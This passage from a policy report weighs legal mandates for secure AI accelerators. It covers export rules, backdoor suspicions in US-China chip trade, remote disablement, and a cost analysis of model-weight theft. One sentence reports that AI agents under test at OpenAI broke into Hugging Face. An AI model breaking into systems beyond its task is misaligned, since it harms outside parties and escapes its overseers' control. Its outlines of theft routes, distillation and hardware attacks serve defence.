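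An agreement between states could cover all four chips, but only if each state turned it into domestic law. Existing agreements offer limited help, partly because China belongs to neither the Wassenaar Arrangement nor the Common Criteria arrangement. Wassenaar coordinates export controls among about 40 countries, but it works by consensus and leaves each member to decide on its own licences. Common Criteria members accept one another's security certificates, though mostly at the lower assurance levels.

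### Which chips each law reaches

| Lever | Nvidia GPU sold to Malaysia | Nvidia GPU in Texas | Huawei chip in China | Google TPU, rented but never sold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US export conditions, including the Chip Security Act | Yes | No | Claimed for some chips, but not enforceable | Yes if Google installs it abroad, no if it stays in the US |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | No | No | No | Probably not, even in Europe |
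| Chinese rules | No | No | Yes | No |
| US government purchasing | Only if a US agency uses it | Only for government work | No | Yes, when an agency rents it |
| Data-centre licence | If Malaysia adopts one | If the US adopts one | If China adopts one | Yes, in any country that adopts one |
| Agreement between states | If Malaysia or the US joins | If the US joins | If China joins | If the US or the host country joins |

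Export law is strongest where a chip crosses a border, and shipping a TPU to a foreign data centre is an export even if Google still owns it. The July 2025 draft of the Chip Security Act might not have applied to such a TPU, because it covered only products "marketed" for AI data centres, and Google could have argued that it markets a service. The June 2026 text covers products "designed or marketed" for data centres.

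If the TPU stays in Iowa, a foreign customer can use it with only data crossing the border. BIS's November rule restricts shipments to overseas data centres that provide large amounts of computing to Chinese companies, so it doesn't cover a machine in Iowa. Chris McGuire, a former White House official quoted by Shepardson and Freifeld, says the defence bill would make the Commerce Department require a licence for remote access to AI chips. That requirement could cover the foreign customer's use of the TPU, but it would control who uses the chip without requiring any security feature in it.

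A law can affect chips beyond its formal reach if the maker prefers to sell one design everywhere. If the EU required an open root of trust in every accelerator, Nvidia would probably not design a second chip without one for other markets. This works for features built into the silicon. It works less well for firmware, since Nvidia could easily ship a European version, and hardly at all for duties on operators, such as audits. Silicon features are therefore the part of a mandate most likely to spread without a treaty, but they also take the longest to introduce.

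### How payment terminals and TPMs spread

Two kinds of security hardware have reached most of the world without a treaty or a worldwide law.

The payment terminal in a shop is a tamper-responding device. Visa, Mastercard and three other card companies founded a standards council in 2006. Laboratories test terminals against the council's standard, the council lists the models that pass, and approvals expire after some years. The card companies' contracts bind the banks, which in turn bind the shops, so a shop that refuses the rules can't take cards.

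The card companies used financial pressure as well as bans. To get American shops to accept chip cards, they announced that from October 2015 losses from counterfeit cards would fall on whichever side, the shop or the card's issuer, had not adopted the new technology. Shops could keep their old terminals if they were willing to pay for the fraud. Petrol stations, whose pumps were expensive to replace, had until April 2021.

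Certified terminals could still be compromised. In 2008 Saar Drimer, Steven Murdoch and Ross Anderson of the University of Cambridge showed that a paper clip could tap the card data inside a certified terminal used in Britain. The clip reached a wire that the tamper sensors didn't cover, much as TEE.fail's probe reaches the memory next to a protected processor. The payment system survived because one compromised terminal exposes only the cards used in it, whereas a thief who breaks into one AI server may get the whole model.

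The Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a small root of trust for PCs, came out of the trusted-computing plans that Schoen criticised in 2003. For years, few people cared about it. Microsoft then required version 2.0 in new Windows 10 computers from July 2016 and made it a condition of Windows 11 in 2021. By that time, many processors included TPM functions in firmware, so meeting the requirement often added no hardware cost. Owners of older PCs could keep Windows 10, but free support ended in October 2025 and businesses had to pay for further security updates. Others installed Windows 11 without the module.

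The TPM's designers also had to deal with China, which had developed its own version with Chinese algorithms. They made the choice of algorithms flexible in TPM 2.0 and included the Chinese ones, so a maker could build to a single standard for China and other markets. An attestation standard for accelerators could do the same.

Both devices spread because a private body controlled something nearly everybody wanted and gave them years to adapt. The closest equivalent in AI is a laboratory with a valuable model. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed to put their weights only on chips that passed a common test, every cloud company that wanted to serve those models would have to buy such chips, whether in Texas or Malaysia. The three companies would need to be careful not to break competition law. Their agreement would not constrain a data centre that trains its own models or runs ones that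 anybody can download.

A liability rule is harder to copy. Card fraud happens every day and banks can count it, so a shop can work out whether a new terminal pays for itself. Theft of model weights is rare and secret, and the victim may never learn which server leaked them. A law could still make operators who use uncertified chips liable for a proven theft, but most operators would treat that as a remote risk. Insurers and customers would probably have more influence, since they can ask for a certificate before a theft happens.

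### Who could refuse, and what it would cost

Malaysia could tell its data centres not to accept American location checks, but it would risk losing access to Nvidia's chips. Under BIS's November rule, countries that tolerate evasion could also face import restrictions and a lower standing in the US export system. That is a lot to lose while Nvidia's products are far ahead, but it becomes less as Huawei's improve. The waiver in the Chip Security Act shows that its drafters have considered this. As a possible incentive, the Act also requires the Secretary to report on whether countries could get easier access to chips that carry the security mechanisms.

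Nvidia can hardly refuse a condition on exports, but it can lobby against one. The Business Times reports that Nvidia led a successful campaign in 2025 to remove another export measure, the GAIN AI Act, from that year's defence bill. A European requirement would be harder to avoid once in force. Nvidia could threaten to stop selling in Europe, but if it did stop, it would lose a large market to AMD or any other company willing to comply.

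China would lose the least by refusing a shared security standard, because the United States can't threaten to cut off chips that it already refuses to sell. The defence bill would ban Blackwell sales to China for at least 18 months. The United States could offer to lift part of the ban in exchange for a shared standard, but many members of Congress want the ban for its own sake, and China has been telling its data centres to do without American chips.

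The United States could also refuse to bind itself, as it does in the June text. Congress could regulate the GPU in Texas more easily than the other three chips, and leaving it out does Congress no harm at home. But the omission would weaken any request for similar features in Huawei's chips, since China could ask why American data centres don't need them.

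## Gaining the trust of buyers and states that suspect the maker

An American official may see a location check as simple theft protection, but a buyer in China or Malaysia sees a function that a foreign government ordered into a machine the buyer paid for, built by a company that has to obey that government. A laboratory can show that a chip does what its documents describe, but it can't easily rule out hidden functions, such as one triggered by a secret command. Buyers therefore judge the maker's promises and the laws it must follow as well as the hardware, and a proposed law can make them distrust the maker even before it passes.

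### The H20 dispute

The H20 is a weakened GPU that Nvidia designed for China to stay within American export limits. The US government blocked sales in April 2025 and let them resume in mid-July. On 31 July, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, summoned Nvidia. The regulator told the company to explain the risks from "vulnerabilities and backdoors" in the H20 and to submit supporting documents, according to a translation in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks*.

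The regulator was suspicious partly because of proposals in Washington. *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, mentions American lawmakers who wanted exported chips to have "tracking and positioning" functions. Members of Congress had introduced the Chip Security Act eleven weeks earlier, and no committee had yet approved it.

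The regulator's notice contained no technical evidence, and Geopolitechs points out that Chinese law doesn't normally treat a summons as a penalty. Nvidia denied the allegation at once. CTV News' *China summons Nvidia over backdoor safety risks in H20 chips* quotes a spokesperson saying that Nvidia's chips have no backdoors that would let anyone access or control them remotely.

A few days later Nvidia published a longer statement, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, aimed at Washington as much as Beijing. In it, Nvidia rejected proposals from American "pundits and policymakers" for hardware that could disable GPUs remotely, and compared a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake. Nvidia accepted monitoring and diagnostic software, as long as customers know about it and consent.

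A suspicious buyer can't confirm any of this independently, because most of Nvidia's firmware is closed. Even if today's firmware contains no kill switch, a signed update could add one. The owner could decline updates but would then miss security fixes.

China also had commercial reasons to discourage purchases. *China Reconsiders U.S. AI Processors* describes government funding, tax incentives and pressure on Chinese AI companies to buy domestic processors. By August, Chinese authorities were telling companies to avoid the H20, most firmly for government and national-security work, according to Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025). A government might do this because it feared backdoors or because it wanted to protect its own chipmakers, so the policy alone doesn't show which concern mattered more.

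### Suspicion from both governments

The same thing happened with a better chip, the H200. In December 2025 President Trump approved its sale to China in return for a 25 per cent payment (*Regulations and implications of selling NVIDIA's H200 chips*). In early January 2026, China was expected to let companies buy the chip for commercial use but to bar the military, government agencies, critical infrastructure and state-owned enterprises from doing so on security grounds (The Decoder, *China reportedly tightens Nvidia H200 restrictions, limits purchases to special cases*, citing Bloomberg). A week later, customs officials told companies to stop importing it altogether, according to MLex's *China tightens tech supply chains with Nvidia H200 curbs, software ban* (2026).

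When US senators moved in July to add the Chip Security Act and two other export bills to the defence bill, the Chinese embassy in Washington protested. The remarks quoted in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) are about trade and supply chains and don't mention backdoors.

By December, American politicians distrusted Nvidia too. Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, asked whether "supposedly American companies" could be entrusted with sensitive technology "without perpetual oversight" (Hendrix, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, 2026). Four days later, House committees released testimony from Nvidia's top lawyer about its purchase of Mellanox, the Israeli company behind much of the networking in AI clusters. To get Chinese approval, Nvidia had accepted "non public" conditions,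 including a promise not to move key Mellanox technology to the United States, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Nvidia Agreed to ‘Non Public’ Conditions With China to Get Key Technology* (2026).

That promise was about Chinese customers' access to products and isn't evidence of a backdoor. But it shows that a government able to block a deal can get commitments from Nvidia that its other customers never see. A Chinese buyer could reasonably wonder what commitments the US government has obtained in the same way.

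### The backdoor objection, feature by feature

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy, an American policy group, argues against requiring functions that let an outsider query or control a chip, because they give attackers a new target. American and allied governments use the same chips, so anyone who finds a flaw can exploit it in their systems. Older chips may keep the flaw for years. The group also argues that foreign customers, worried about hackers or the US government, will buy from somebody else.

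The fear that outsiders will take over an official access path has a real basis. In 2004 and 2005, unknown intruders used interception functions built into Vodafone Greece's telephone exchanges to tap about 100 phones, including the prime minister's. Vodafone hadn't even bought the software to operate those functions. But the features proposed for AI chips would give an outsider very different powers.

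| Feature | What an outsider learns | What an outsider can make the chip do | What a thief can do with the relevant key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attestation | Identity, firmware and security settings | Sign a report | Pass off a fake or altered chip as genuine |
| Location check | Identity, greatest possible distance, whether the chip is online | Sign a random number | Answer on behalf of a chip that has moved |
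| Remote disablement | Whether the chip obeyed | Stop working | Stop every chip that accepts the key |

Suspicion of the maker is a weak objection to attestation. An attestation report doesn't include the owner's data, and the owner can decide who may request one. The maker can still revoke a chip's certificate, but a buyer who controls both the chips and the models can run its own verifier and ignore the revocation.

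Location checks are a harder case. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy worries that attackers could use them to learn where the chips in sensitive government and military systems are. A single data centre's location is rarely secret, but a list of every chip in a country would interest any intelligence service. The check also needs software that communicates with the outside world, and that software can have flaws.

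The buyer can limit how much data the chips could leak by controlling their network connection. If each of 1,000 chips answers one challenge a day with a 96-byte signature, a common size, and the buyer's firewall blocks everything else, the chips can send out only 96,000 bytes a day. Even if they secretly filled every signature with stolen data, they would need about 28,000 years to leak one terabyte of model weights. But an encryption key is only 32 bytes and would fit in a single answer, so the buyer still has a reason to inspect the code that produces the signatures.

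The objection applies fully to remote disablement. The function is designed to stop the chip, so it would be dangerous even if it were public and free of programming mistakes. A thief with the signing key could shut down data centres in many countries at once, and so could the government that lawfully holds it, perhaps during a trade dispute. Nvidia lists medical scanners and air-traffic radar among the systems that use its GPUs. Publishing the design would let buyers confirm how the function works, but they would still have to trust whoever can operate it.

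### How far the Clipper comparison goes

Nvidia and the Center for Cybersecurity Policy both cite the Clipper chip, which the US government introduced in 1993 to encrypt telephone calls with a classified algorithm. Each encrypted call carried a 128-bit field containing the key for that call, encrypted with a second key unique to the chip. Two US government agencies each held half of the second key, so officials with legal authority could combine the halves and listen to the call.

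In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found a flaw in how the receiving chip checked this field. The 16-bit checksum had only 65,536 possible values, so a user could try random fields until one passed, which Blaze estimated would take about 42 minutes on average. The call would still be encrypted, but officials would find no usable key in the field.

Blaze's attack on Clipper let users keep the encryption and escape the surveillance. It didn't help a stranger listen to anyone, although the Center for Cybersecurity Policy describes it as unauthorised access through the backdoor. Clipper is therefore better evidence that owners will defeat a control they dislike than that hackers will exploit one. The Greek wiretaps are much better evidence of the risk from hackers.

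The comparison with the Clipper chip is strongest commercially. According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy, only one commercial phone ever contained the chip. Foreign customers had no reason to buy encryption with a secret design and keys held by the US government, and splitting the key between two US agencies did not protect them from that government. But Clipper was voluntary and competed with encryption products that had no backdoor, whereas a company that needs thousands of advanced accelerators has far fewer alternatives.

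Clipper also gave officials access to the content of private calls, while a location check yields only a measured delay and a signature. Remote disablement exposes no content either, but like Clipper it gives whoever holds the keys power over every device, and this similarity is more important than the difference.

### What the bill's supporters reply

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an American advocacy group, answers most of these points in a defence of the 2025 version of the Chip Security Act. It says the bill "explicitly forbids" kill switches, but the wording it quotes is weaker, providing only that the bill "may not be construed as requiring" them. A later law could still require them, and Foster already plans a licensing bill. The original bill's study of how to change smuggled chips gives foreign buyers another reason to see the location check as a first step.

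Supporters also use Nvidia's own words against it. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund quotes the company as saying that software features "controlled by the user, are not hardware backdoors", but leaves out the word "optional" from the start of that sentence, which matters because a feature required by law isn't optional. Nvidia has since weakened its position by deciding to make Fleet Intelligence compulsory for foreign neoclouds.

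On privacy, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund argues that chip operators already collect more revealing data, such as power consumption, and that exporters would report to the government only when they had credible evidence of diversion or tampering. This should reassure an American customer more than a Chinese one, who will assume that the US government can demand the rest of the data. The group also says a ping can place a chip within about 50 miles. At 100 kilometres per millisecond of round trip, the reply would have to arrive within about 0.8 milliseconds, so this precision is available only near a landmark. Elsewhere the check is less precise than its supporters suggest, which makes it less intrusive for buyers worried about surveillance but also less useful to regulators.

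Supporters' best argument is that a location check could let allies such as Malaysia buy more chips. If the United States can't tell where its chips go, it has to either restrict sales to every country with a smuggling problem or accept the smuggling. Malaysia would benefit from the check if the United States then allows those sales, but the June 2026 text of the bill only requires a report on easier access. China would gain nothing, since the check exists to keep chips away from it.

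### Whether buyers would switch

Chinese companies kept trying to buy Nvidia's chips after the H20 dispute. The Decoder reports that Alibaba and ByteDance were each ready to order more than 200,000 H200s. By mid-January 2026 Chinese firms had ordered over two million at about $27,000 each, according to Tech Newsday's *Chinese customs blocks Nvidia’s H200 imports, sources say*. Those orders were worth about $54 billion and were for nearly three times the 700,000 chips Nvidia had in stock.

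These firms knew about the alleged backdoors and still wanted the product. Smuggling suggests the same, because its customers accept legal risk and a chip without proper support. Nvidia nevertheless lost most of its Chinese business because the Chinese government kept buyers away. According to Tech Newsday, Huang said the company's share of China's AI chip market had fallen to zero after China blocked the H20. A mandate's effect on sales to China therefore depends mainly on whether it gives Beijing another reason or excuse to block them.

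A Malaysian data centre that objects to a location check required by US law gains nothing by switching from Nvidia to AMD, which would have to follow the same law. Huawei is the main alternative, but buyers may have the same doubts about the Chinese government, and BIS has warned that using some Huawei chips may violate US export controls. Moving software written for Nvidia's chips also takes work. Few buyers are likely to switch just to avoid a location check, but a government that expects a quarrel with Washington might accept much slower chips to avoid a kill switch.

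A proven backdoor would do far more harm than a suspected one. CTILS's *Experts* (2025), a reposted Chinese news report, cites Chinese experts who say a proven backdoor would deal a huge blow to Nvidia's global business. They are probably right, so Nvidia has a strong commercial reason to keep backdoors out of its chips, unless a law compels it to add one and keep it secret.

### Publishing the design

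Nvidia could adopt an open root of trust such as Caliptra and publish the source code of its firmware. If anyone can build an identical copy of the firmware from that code, a Chinese engineer could do so and compare its hash with the one in the chip's attestation report.

Britain tried a limited version of this with Huawei's telephone equipment. From 2010, security-cleared staff examined the company's source code at a centre in Banbury that Huawei funded and British officials oversaw. They found many flaws, which British officials attributed to poor engineering and not to Chinese state interference. The staff also had trouble confirming that the network was running the code they had read, and by 2019 the centre's oversight board could offer only limited assurance. In 2020, after American sanctions forced Huawei to change its chip suppliers, the government ordered the company out of Britain's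 5G networks despite ten years of inspections.

Publishing the design of one security block also leaves the rest of the accelerator closed. Nvidia won't give a rival the full layout of its best GPU, and a hidden function elsewhere on the chip might bypass the open block. The chip would need to isolate the security block so that the closed circuits couldn't read its keys or forge its signatures.

A public design also doesn't prove what the factory made. In 2013 Georg Becker and colleagues showed how to weaken a processor's random-number generator by changing only the doping, the traces of impurities that determine how each transistor conducts. The wiring stayed the same and the generator passed its standard tests, but an attacker could guess keys made from its output. A suspicious buyer therefore has to examine real chips as well as the design. Other researchers later found that an electron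 microscope can reveal such changes.

### Taking chips apart

An independent laboratory can buy finished chips, strip them layer by layer, photograph each layer and compare the images with the design. In 2023 Endres Puschner and colleagues in Germany tried this on four chips after secretly altering the design files to differ from the silicon in 40 places. They found 37 of the differences and missed three, all on the most advanced chip, which was made with a 28-nanometre process. Nvidia's current GPUs use much finer processes and have tens of billions of transistors, so the same work would be far slower and probably less reliable.

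If the factory changed the masks, the stencils that define the circuit, every chip made with them has the change, so taking one apart could be enough to find it. But a saboteur might alter only some chips, such as those going to a particular country. The buyer should therefore choose samples from its own deliveries after they arrive. To be 95 per cent sure of finding a change that affects 1 per cent of chips, it would need about 300 samples, which would cost about $8 million at the H200's price. A large state can easily afford that, but a small data centre company would have to rely on the results of somebody else's inspection.

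The laboratory also needs the design files, and the maker will fear that a rival's inspectors will copy them. The maker could instead give the files to a neutral laboratory while both sides watch the work, but they would then have to trust that laboratory's equipment and staff. Inspection also destroys the sampled chips, so nobody examines the ones that go into service, and it cannot cover firmware that the maker releases afterwards.

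### Sharing the keys

Several parties can share control over firmware updates by requiring more than one signature. If a chip accepts an update only when *k* out of *n* key-holders have signed it, any *k* of them can approve an update, and any *n* − *k* + 1 can block it by refusing to sign.

Suppose the United States, China, the EU, Singapore and an international technical body each hold one key. If an update needs three signatures, the United States could install a kill switch by persuading two others, even if China objected, so China would probably insist on a veto. But if all five must sign, any one of them could also delay a security fix, perhaps while its own intelligence service exploits the flaw.

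FlexHEG, a proposal to seal an accelerator together with a guarantee processor, would require participating states to sign any change to its rules. States could start with a narrow rule, such as a limit on the size of training runs, and revise it together later. This would answer the fear that a foreign government will quietly turn a location check into a licence, because the states harmed by that change would have to sign it.

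The agreement would have to specify what happens when the parties disagree. One option is to let the chips continue under the old rules, which protects buyers from sudden shutdowns but keeps outdated limits in force. The parties might also want an easier procedure for urgent repairs than for new restrictions. Both arrive as signed code and the chip can't distinguish them, so every party would need engineers who could read each repair quickly and spot any restriction hidden in it.

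Shared keys don't prove that a chip contains only the agreed locks. The chip might check for five signatures as promised but also accept a sixth key that only the factory knows. Finding that key would still require inspecting the design files and examining the chip under a microscope. The parties could reduce their dependence on one factory by putting two security processors on each board, one made by each side, and requiring both to approve every update. A hidden key in either the American or the Chinese processor would then not be enough to change the rules. The accelerator between them would still come from a single maker, and either side could halt all updates by withholding its processor's approval.

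## Deciding whether a mandate is worth its cost

The case for requiring secure chips by law depends on five claims. Theft or sabotage of an advanced model would harm people outside the company that built it. Because the company doesn't bear that harm, it spends too little on prevention. Secure hardware blocks attacks that software can't. Few companies design and make AI chips, so one rule can cover most of them. And chips take years to redesign, so waiting would prolong the risk. Anyone who rejects any of these claims has a good reason to prefer a milder policy. The argument for location checks is separate because it mainly concerns chip smuggling.

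### Who pays when someone steals a model

A thief who has a model's weights can cheaply remove its built-in safeguards. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites an experiment in which researchers undid a model's safety training with as few as ten examples, for less than $0.20. They used OpenAI's own fine-tuning service, where the company could have noticed, but nobody would notice a thief doing the same on private machines. If the model can plan a cyberattack, most of the victims will be people who never dealt with the laboratory that built it.

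Failures inside laboratories have already hurt outsiders. In 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. CBS News' *The OpenAI-Hugging Face hack was just the beginning, experts say* quotes an expert who concluded that what happens inside these companies "now clearly affects everyone outside of them." But nobody stole a model, and secure chips wouldn't have prevented the break-in, because they protect a program from interference and don't control what it does to others.

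The main objection to a mandate is that anybody can legally download capable models. According to Gomes, Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models by 2025, and free tools run smaller versions of them on ordinary computers. If a free model is nearly as good as a stolen one, the theft adds little harm. Gomes also argues that restricting access to models without offering a supervised alternative may lead people to use them without oversight.

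This is a good objection for most models, but not for the newest ones. If a free model of equal ability appears a year after the theft, the thief has had a year's lead. That lead hardly matters if the stolen model writes essays, but it could matter a great deal if the model finds security flaws, because defenders need the time to fix them. The harm to outsiders therefore depends on what the model can do and how far it is ahead of the free ones. If a law protected every model equally, much of the money spent on compliance would go to protecting models not worth stealing.

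### What companies buy without a law

Suppose a theft would cost a laboratory $20 billion and everyone else $380 billion. A measure that lowers the yearly chance of theft by half a percentage point is worth $2 billion a year to society but only $100 million to the laboratory. If the measure costs $1 billion a year, the laboratory won't buy it, although society would gain. This is the usual economic argument for regulation, and it holds only if the harm to outsiders is as large as supporters fear.

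Companies do buy some protection. *Unlocking the Future of Data Security* (Bues, 2025) reports a July 2025 survey of 600 IT managers by the research firm IDC. Of their organisations, 18 per cent used confidential computing in production, 57 per cent were piloting or testing it, and 19 per cent planned to deploy it within two years. The paper describes the first two groups, 75 per cent in total, as "already using" it, although most of them were only piloting or testing it. An industry group that promotes the technology sponsored the survey, and everyone surveyed works on systems that handle confidential data, so the figures for business as a whole are probably lower. The figures also cover confidential computing in general, not just on AI accelerators.

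For AI models, Jain, Go and Mahajan (2026), in *CLOAKLM*, write that most inference still runs without confidential computing, and blame delays of about 10 to 20 per cent. Better-configured software has since brought the loss much lower in some tests. The managers in the IDC survey were also more worried about other things:

| Challenge in adopting confidential computing | Share of managers who named it |
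|---|---|
| Checking the chain of attestation | 84.5% |
| Niche technology with few proven uses | 77.7% |
| Lack of skilled staff | 74.7% |
| Differences between cloud providers that lock customers in | 68.2% |
| Lack of standards | 62.2% |
| Loss of performance | 21.3% |

Nvidia has sold GPUs with attestation and enclaves since the H100, but many owners leave these features off. A law requiring chipmakers to include them in every chip would change little for those owners. Common formats, free reference values and trained staff would help them more.

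Demand for secure AI hardware is growing without a law that requires it. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia, Palantir, and others restrict advanced AI model usage over privacy concerns* describes large buyers limiting their use of advanced models because they worry about their own secrets. In September 2026 Cohere began offering inference in which neither it nor the cloud provider can read a customer's data, according to Kerner's *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* (2026). A month later Nvidia launched Confidential Bare Metal, which lets developers of frontier models run them on dedicated servers in other companies' data centres while protecting both model and data, according to Sina's *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (2026).

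Customers who pay for enclaves to hide their prompts also help hide the laboratory's weights from the operator, so their spending incidentally gives outsiders some protection. Few customers ask for tamper protection, so the market gives outsiders much less protection against a state that opens the server. The claim that companies spend too little is therefore convincing for tamper protection but weaker for enclaves.

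### How thieves have got in

Public evidence on stolen weights is limited. RAND counted one clear case by 2024, and arguably a second, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked permanently. The first was Meta's LLaMA. Meta let approved researchers download the weights in early 2023, and within about a week somebody had posted them online. Secure chips wouldn't have helped, because the researchers needed readable weights to study. The second was a model from the French company Mistral that a customer's employee posted online in January 2024. Mistral could have prevented this by encrypting the weights so that they could be used only inside the customer's attested GPUs.

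The best-documented theft of AI secrets was of technical documents, not model weights. In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. Ding had uploaded more than 2,000 pages about Google's TPU and GPU systems to a personal cloud account between 2022 and 2023, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. He was an employee copying documents from the company's network, so no feature of the chips they described would have stopped him. Experts in the study by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues considered bribery, careless talk and similar human routes to algorithmic secrets highly feasible for attackers at every level, from amateurs to leading states.

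Companies can also copy much of a model's ability without access to its weights, by asking it many questions and training their own model on the answers, which is called distillation. Six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI, have extracted billions of tokens from American models this way since late 2024, according to *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), an advisory from the American agencies NSA, CISA and FBI. The companies sent requests through cloud providers and a grey market of proxies, and shared premium subscriptions among teams of developers.

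Enclaves protect a model's weights but can't prevent distillation, because authorised users still receive the model's answers. Gomes nevertheless lists enclaves as a defence against "model extraction / distillation". They may also make distillation harder to detect. The agencies advise laboratories to look for suspicious prompts, alter answers to suspected copiers, and share intelligence. If an enclave hides customers' prompts from the laboratory, the laboratory can look for suspicious ones only by running the detector inside the enclave.

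Attackers can also get around secure hardware by stealing passwords. One of RAND's examples is the breach of LastPass, a company that stores people's passwords. Intruders exploited a flaw in media software on an employee's home computer, more than two years after the software's maker had fixed it. They captured the employee's master password and reached the keys to the company's cloud backups. A laboratory could lose its weights the same way, however good its chips are, if one employee's account can change the rules for releasing the decryption key.

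RAND sorted its 38 routes to the weights into nine categories. The last column below applies those categories to today's confidential GPUs.

| RAND's category | Routes | What secure chips add |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | Much against an intruder on the host, little against one who takes over the program inside the enclave |
| Stolen or guessed credentials | 4 | Little if the account controls the release of keys |
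| Flaws in the access-control system | 4 | Little |
| Ways round the main defences, such as forgotten copies | 3 | Nothing for a copy stored elsewhere |
| AI-specific attacks, including distillation | 5 | Nothing against distillation |
| Wiretaps, side channels and links into isolated networks | 3 | Encrypted connections, but some side channels remain |
| Physical access | 7 | Some delay now, and much more once tamper protection exists |
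| Suppliers | 3 | Detection of altered firmware, but not of altered silicon |
| Bribery, extortion and planted staff | 5 | Much against a data-centre technician, little against a laboratory employee with access |

Software is a poor substitute for secure hardware where such hardware helps. Jain and colleagues describe two attacks that read a model from outside the serving program. In one, the attacker records the traffic on the connection between CPU and GPU and reconstructs the model exactly. In the other, a machine that isn't serving the model reads the GPU's memory while that connection is idle. Their software defence shuffles the weights in memory so that stolen data is hard to reassemble. It needs no new chips and barely slows the model, but they describe its goal as "cost imposition, not secrecy", and it fails against an attacker who controls the host's operating system. Confidential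 computing is designed to withstand that attacker.

### Few designers and slow silicon

Jain and colleagues put Nvidia's share of the accelerator market at about 92 per cent. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, says that the Taiwanese foundry TSMC made over 90 per cent of the world's advanced chips as of 2023. A rule binding these two companies would cover most new accelerators.

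A mandate wouldn't cover every AI chip, and even a foundry doesn't always know who its customer is. CSIS cites an allegation that Huawei obtained more than two million chips from TSMC through front companies. How much such gaps matter depends on the purpose of the rule. An agreement to limit secret training has to cover nearly every chip, because a cheat would use the ones it missed. A rule to prevent the theft of model weights only has to cover the chips that hold valuable weights, and American laboratories are unlikely to put theirs on Huawei chips.

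Most of the chips that a thief would want to attack are probably in the United States, but the June 2026 text of the Chip Security Act does not cover chips located there. Gomes cites data from the research group Epoch AI that put about three-quarters of the world's GPU cluster performance in the United States and about 15 per cent in China.

Concentration in chip design also weakens the case for a law. If one company designs nearly all the chips, a few large customers can persuade it to add a feature, and the other customers get it too. GPUs got enclaves in roughly this way. A law would be more useful for features that customers aren't requesting.

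CSIS estimates that major changes to a chip's design take two to three years, which is a reason to start early. Unlike supporters of a mandate, however, CSIS wants NIST to review whether the features are feasible before anyone requires them. TEE.fail is a good reason for caution, because if a mandate had become law in 2024, it might have required every accelerator to rely on the kind of CPU report that researchers forged a year later. The government can start the review and draft the specification now without committing to a mandate, which would save most of the time otherwise lost by waiting.

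### A break-even example

The numbers in this example are illustrative, since nobody has measured most of them. Suppose a mandate costs $2 billion a year and the yearly chance of a serious theft is 5 per cent. Suppose also that 20 per cent of that risk comes through routes that hardware can close, and that the hardware stops half of those thefts. The mandate then lowers the yearly chance of theft by 0.05 × 0.20 × 0.50 = 0.005, or half a percentage point. It pays for itself only if a theft costs society more than $2 billion / 0.005 = $400 billion.

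RAND cites an estimate that NotPetya, a destructive piece of malware that spread in 2017, did more than $10 billion of damage worldwide. To reach $400 billion, the average serious theft would have to do about as much harm as 40 such attacks. The average would also be $400 billion if 99 thefts out of 100 did no harm and the last caused a $40 trillion catastrophe, about a third of the world's yearly output. Readers will therefore find the threshold low or absurdly high depending on whether they think such a catastrophe is possible.

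The table changes one number at a time.

| Number changed | Low value | A theft must cost more than | High value | A theft must cost more than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly cost of the mandate ($2 billion) | $0.7 billion | $140 billion | $20 billion | $4 trillion |
| Yearly chance of a serious theft (5%) | 1% | $2 trillion | 20% | $100 billion |
| Share of risk through routes hardware can close (20%) | 5% | $1.6 trillion | 50% | $160 billion |
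| Share of those thefts stopped (50%) | 10% | $2 trillion | 90% | $222 billion |

Doubling the cost raises the threshold as much as halving any of the three percentages, so the number with the widest plausible range matters most. That number is the cost, which the legislator largely controls. The low figure assumes a law that only requires makers to build the features in. CSIS estimates that designing a leading-edge chip costs more than $700 million, so if makers release ten covered designs a year and the features add a tenth to the cost of each, the total is about $0.7 billion a year. The high figure assumes a law that requires every owner to switch the features on. If the world spends $200 billion a year on covered chips and the features reduce their performance by a tenth, the loss is worth $20 billion a year.

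Lost exports would add to the cost. CSIS fears that foreign buyers will turn to suppliers they consider neutral, and notes that Spain, Portugal and Switzerland have reconsidered buying the American F-35 fighter, partly because of the control its software gives the US. Buyers of accelerators have fewer alternatives, but every $1 billion a year in lost profit would raise the threshold by $200 billion.

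The yearly chance of theft is the next most important number, and it is hard to estimate from past experience. Even if nobody had stolen a frontier model in three years, the chance could still be as high as 63 per cent a year, because at that rate three years would pass without a theft about one time in twenty (0.37<sup>3</sup> ≈ 0.05). Victims may also be unaware of thefts, and national-security experts told RAND that the vast majority of top-level state operations they knew of had never become public.

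We can't work out the share of risk that hardware can address from RAND's list of theft routes. Seven of the 38 routes, or 18 per cent, involve physical access, but the list doesn't show how often thieves use each one. Known cases don't reliably show this either, because a leak that ends up on the internet is much easier to notice than a spy's copy.

The share of thefts stopped is probably lower than the hardware's success rate, since a thief who can't read the server's memory may bribe an employee instead. If half of the blocked thieves succeed by another route, the share stopped falls from 50 to 25 per cent and the threshold doubles to $800 billion. The benefit is also smaller in the first years, when makers are already paying for the features but many older chips are still in use. But secure chips also protect customers' data and might prevent sabotage, and the example leaves out both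 benefits.

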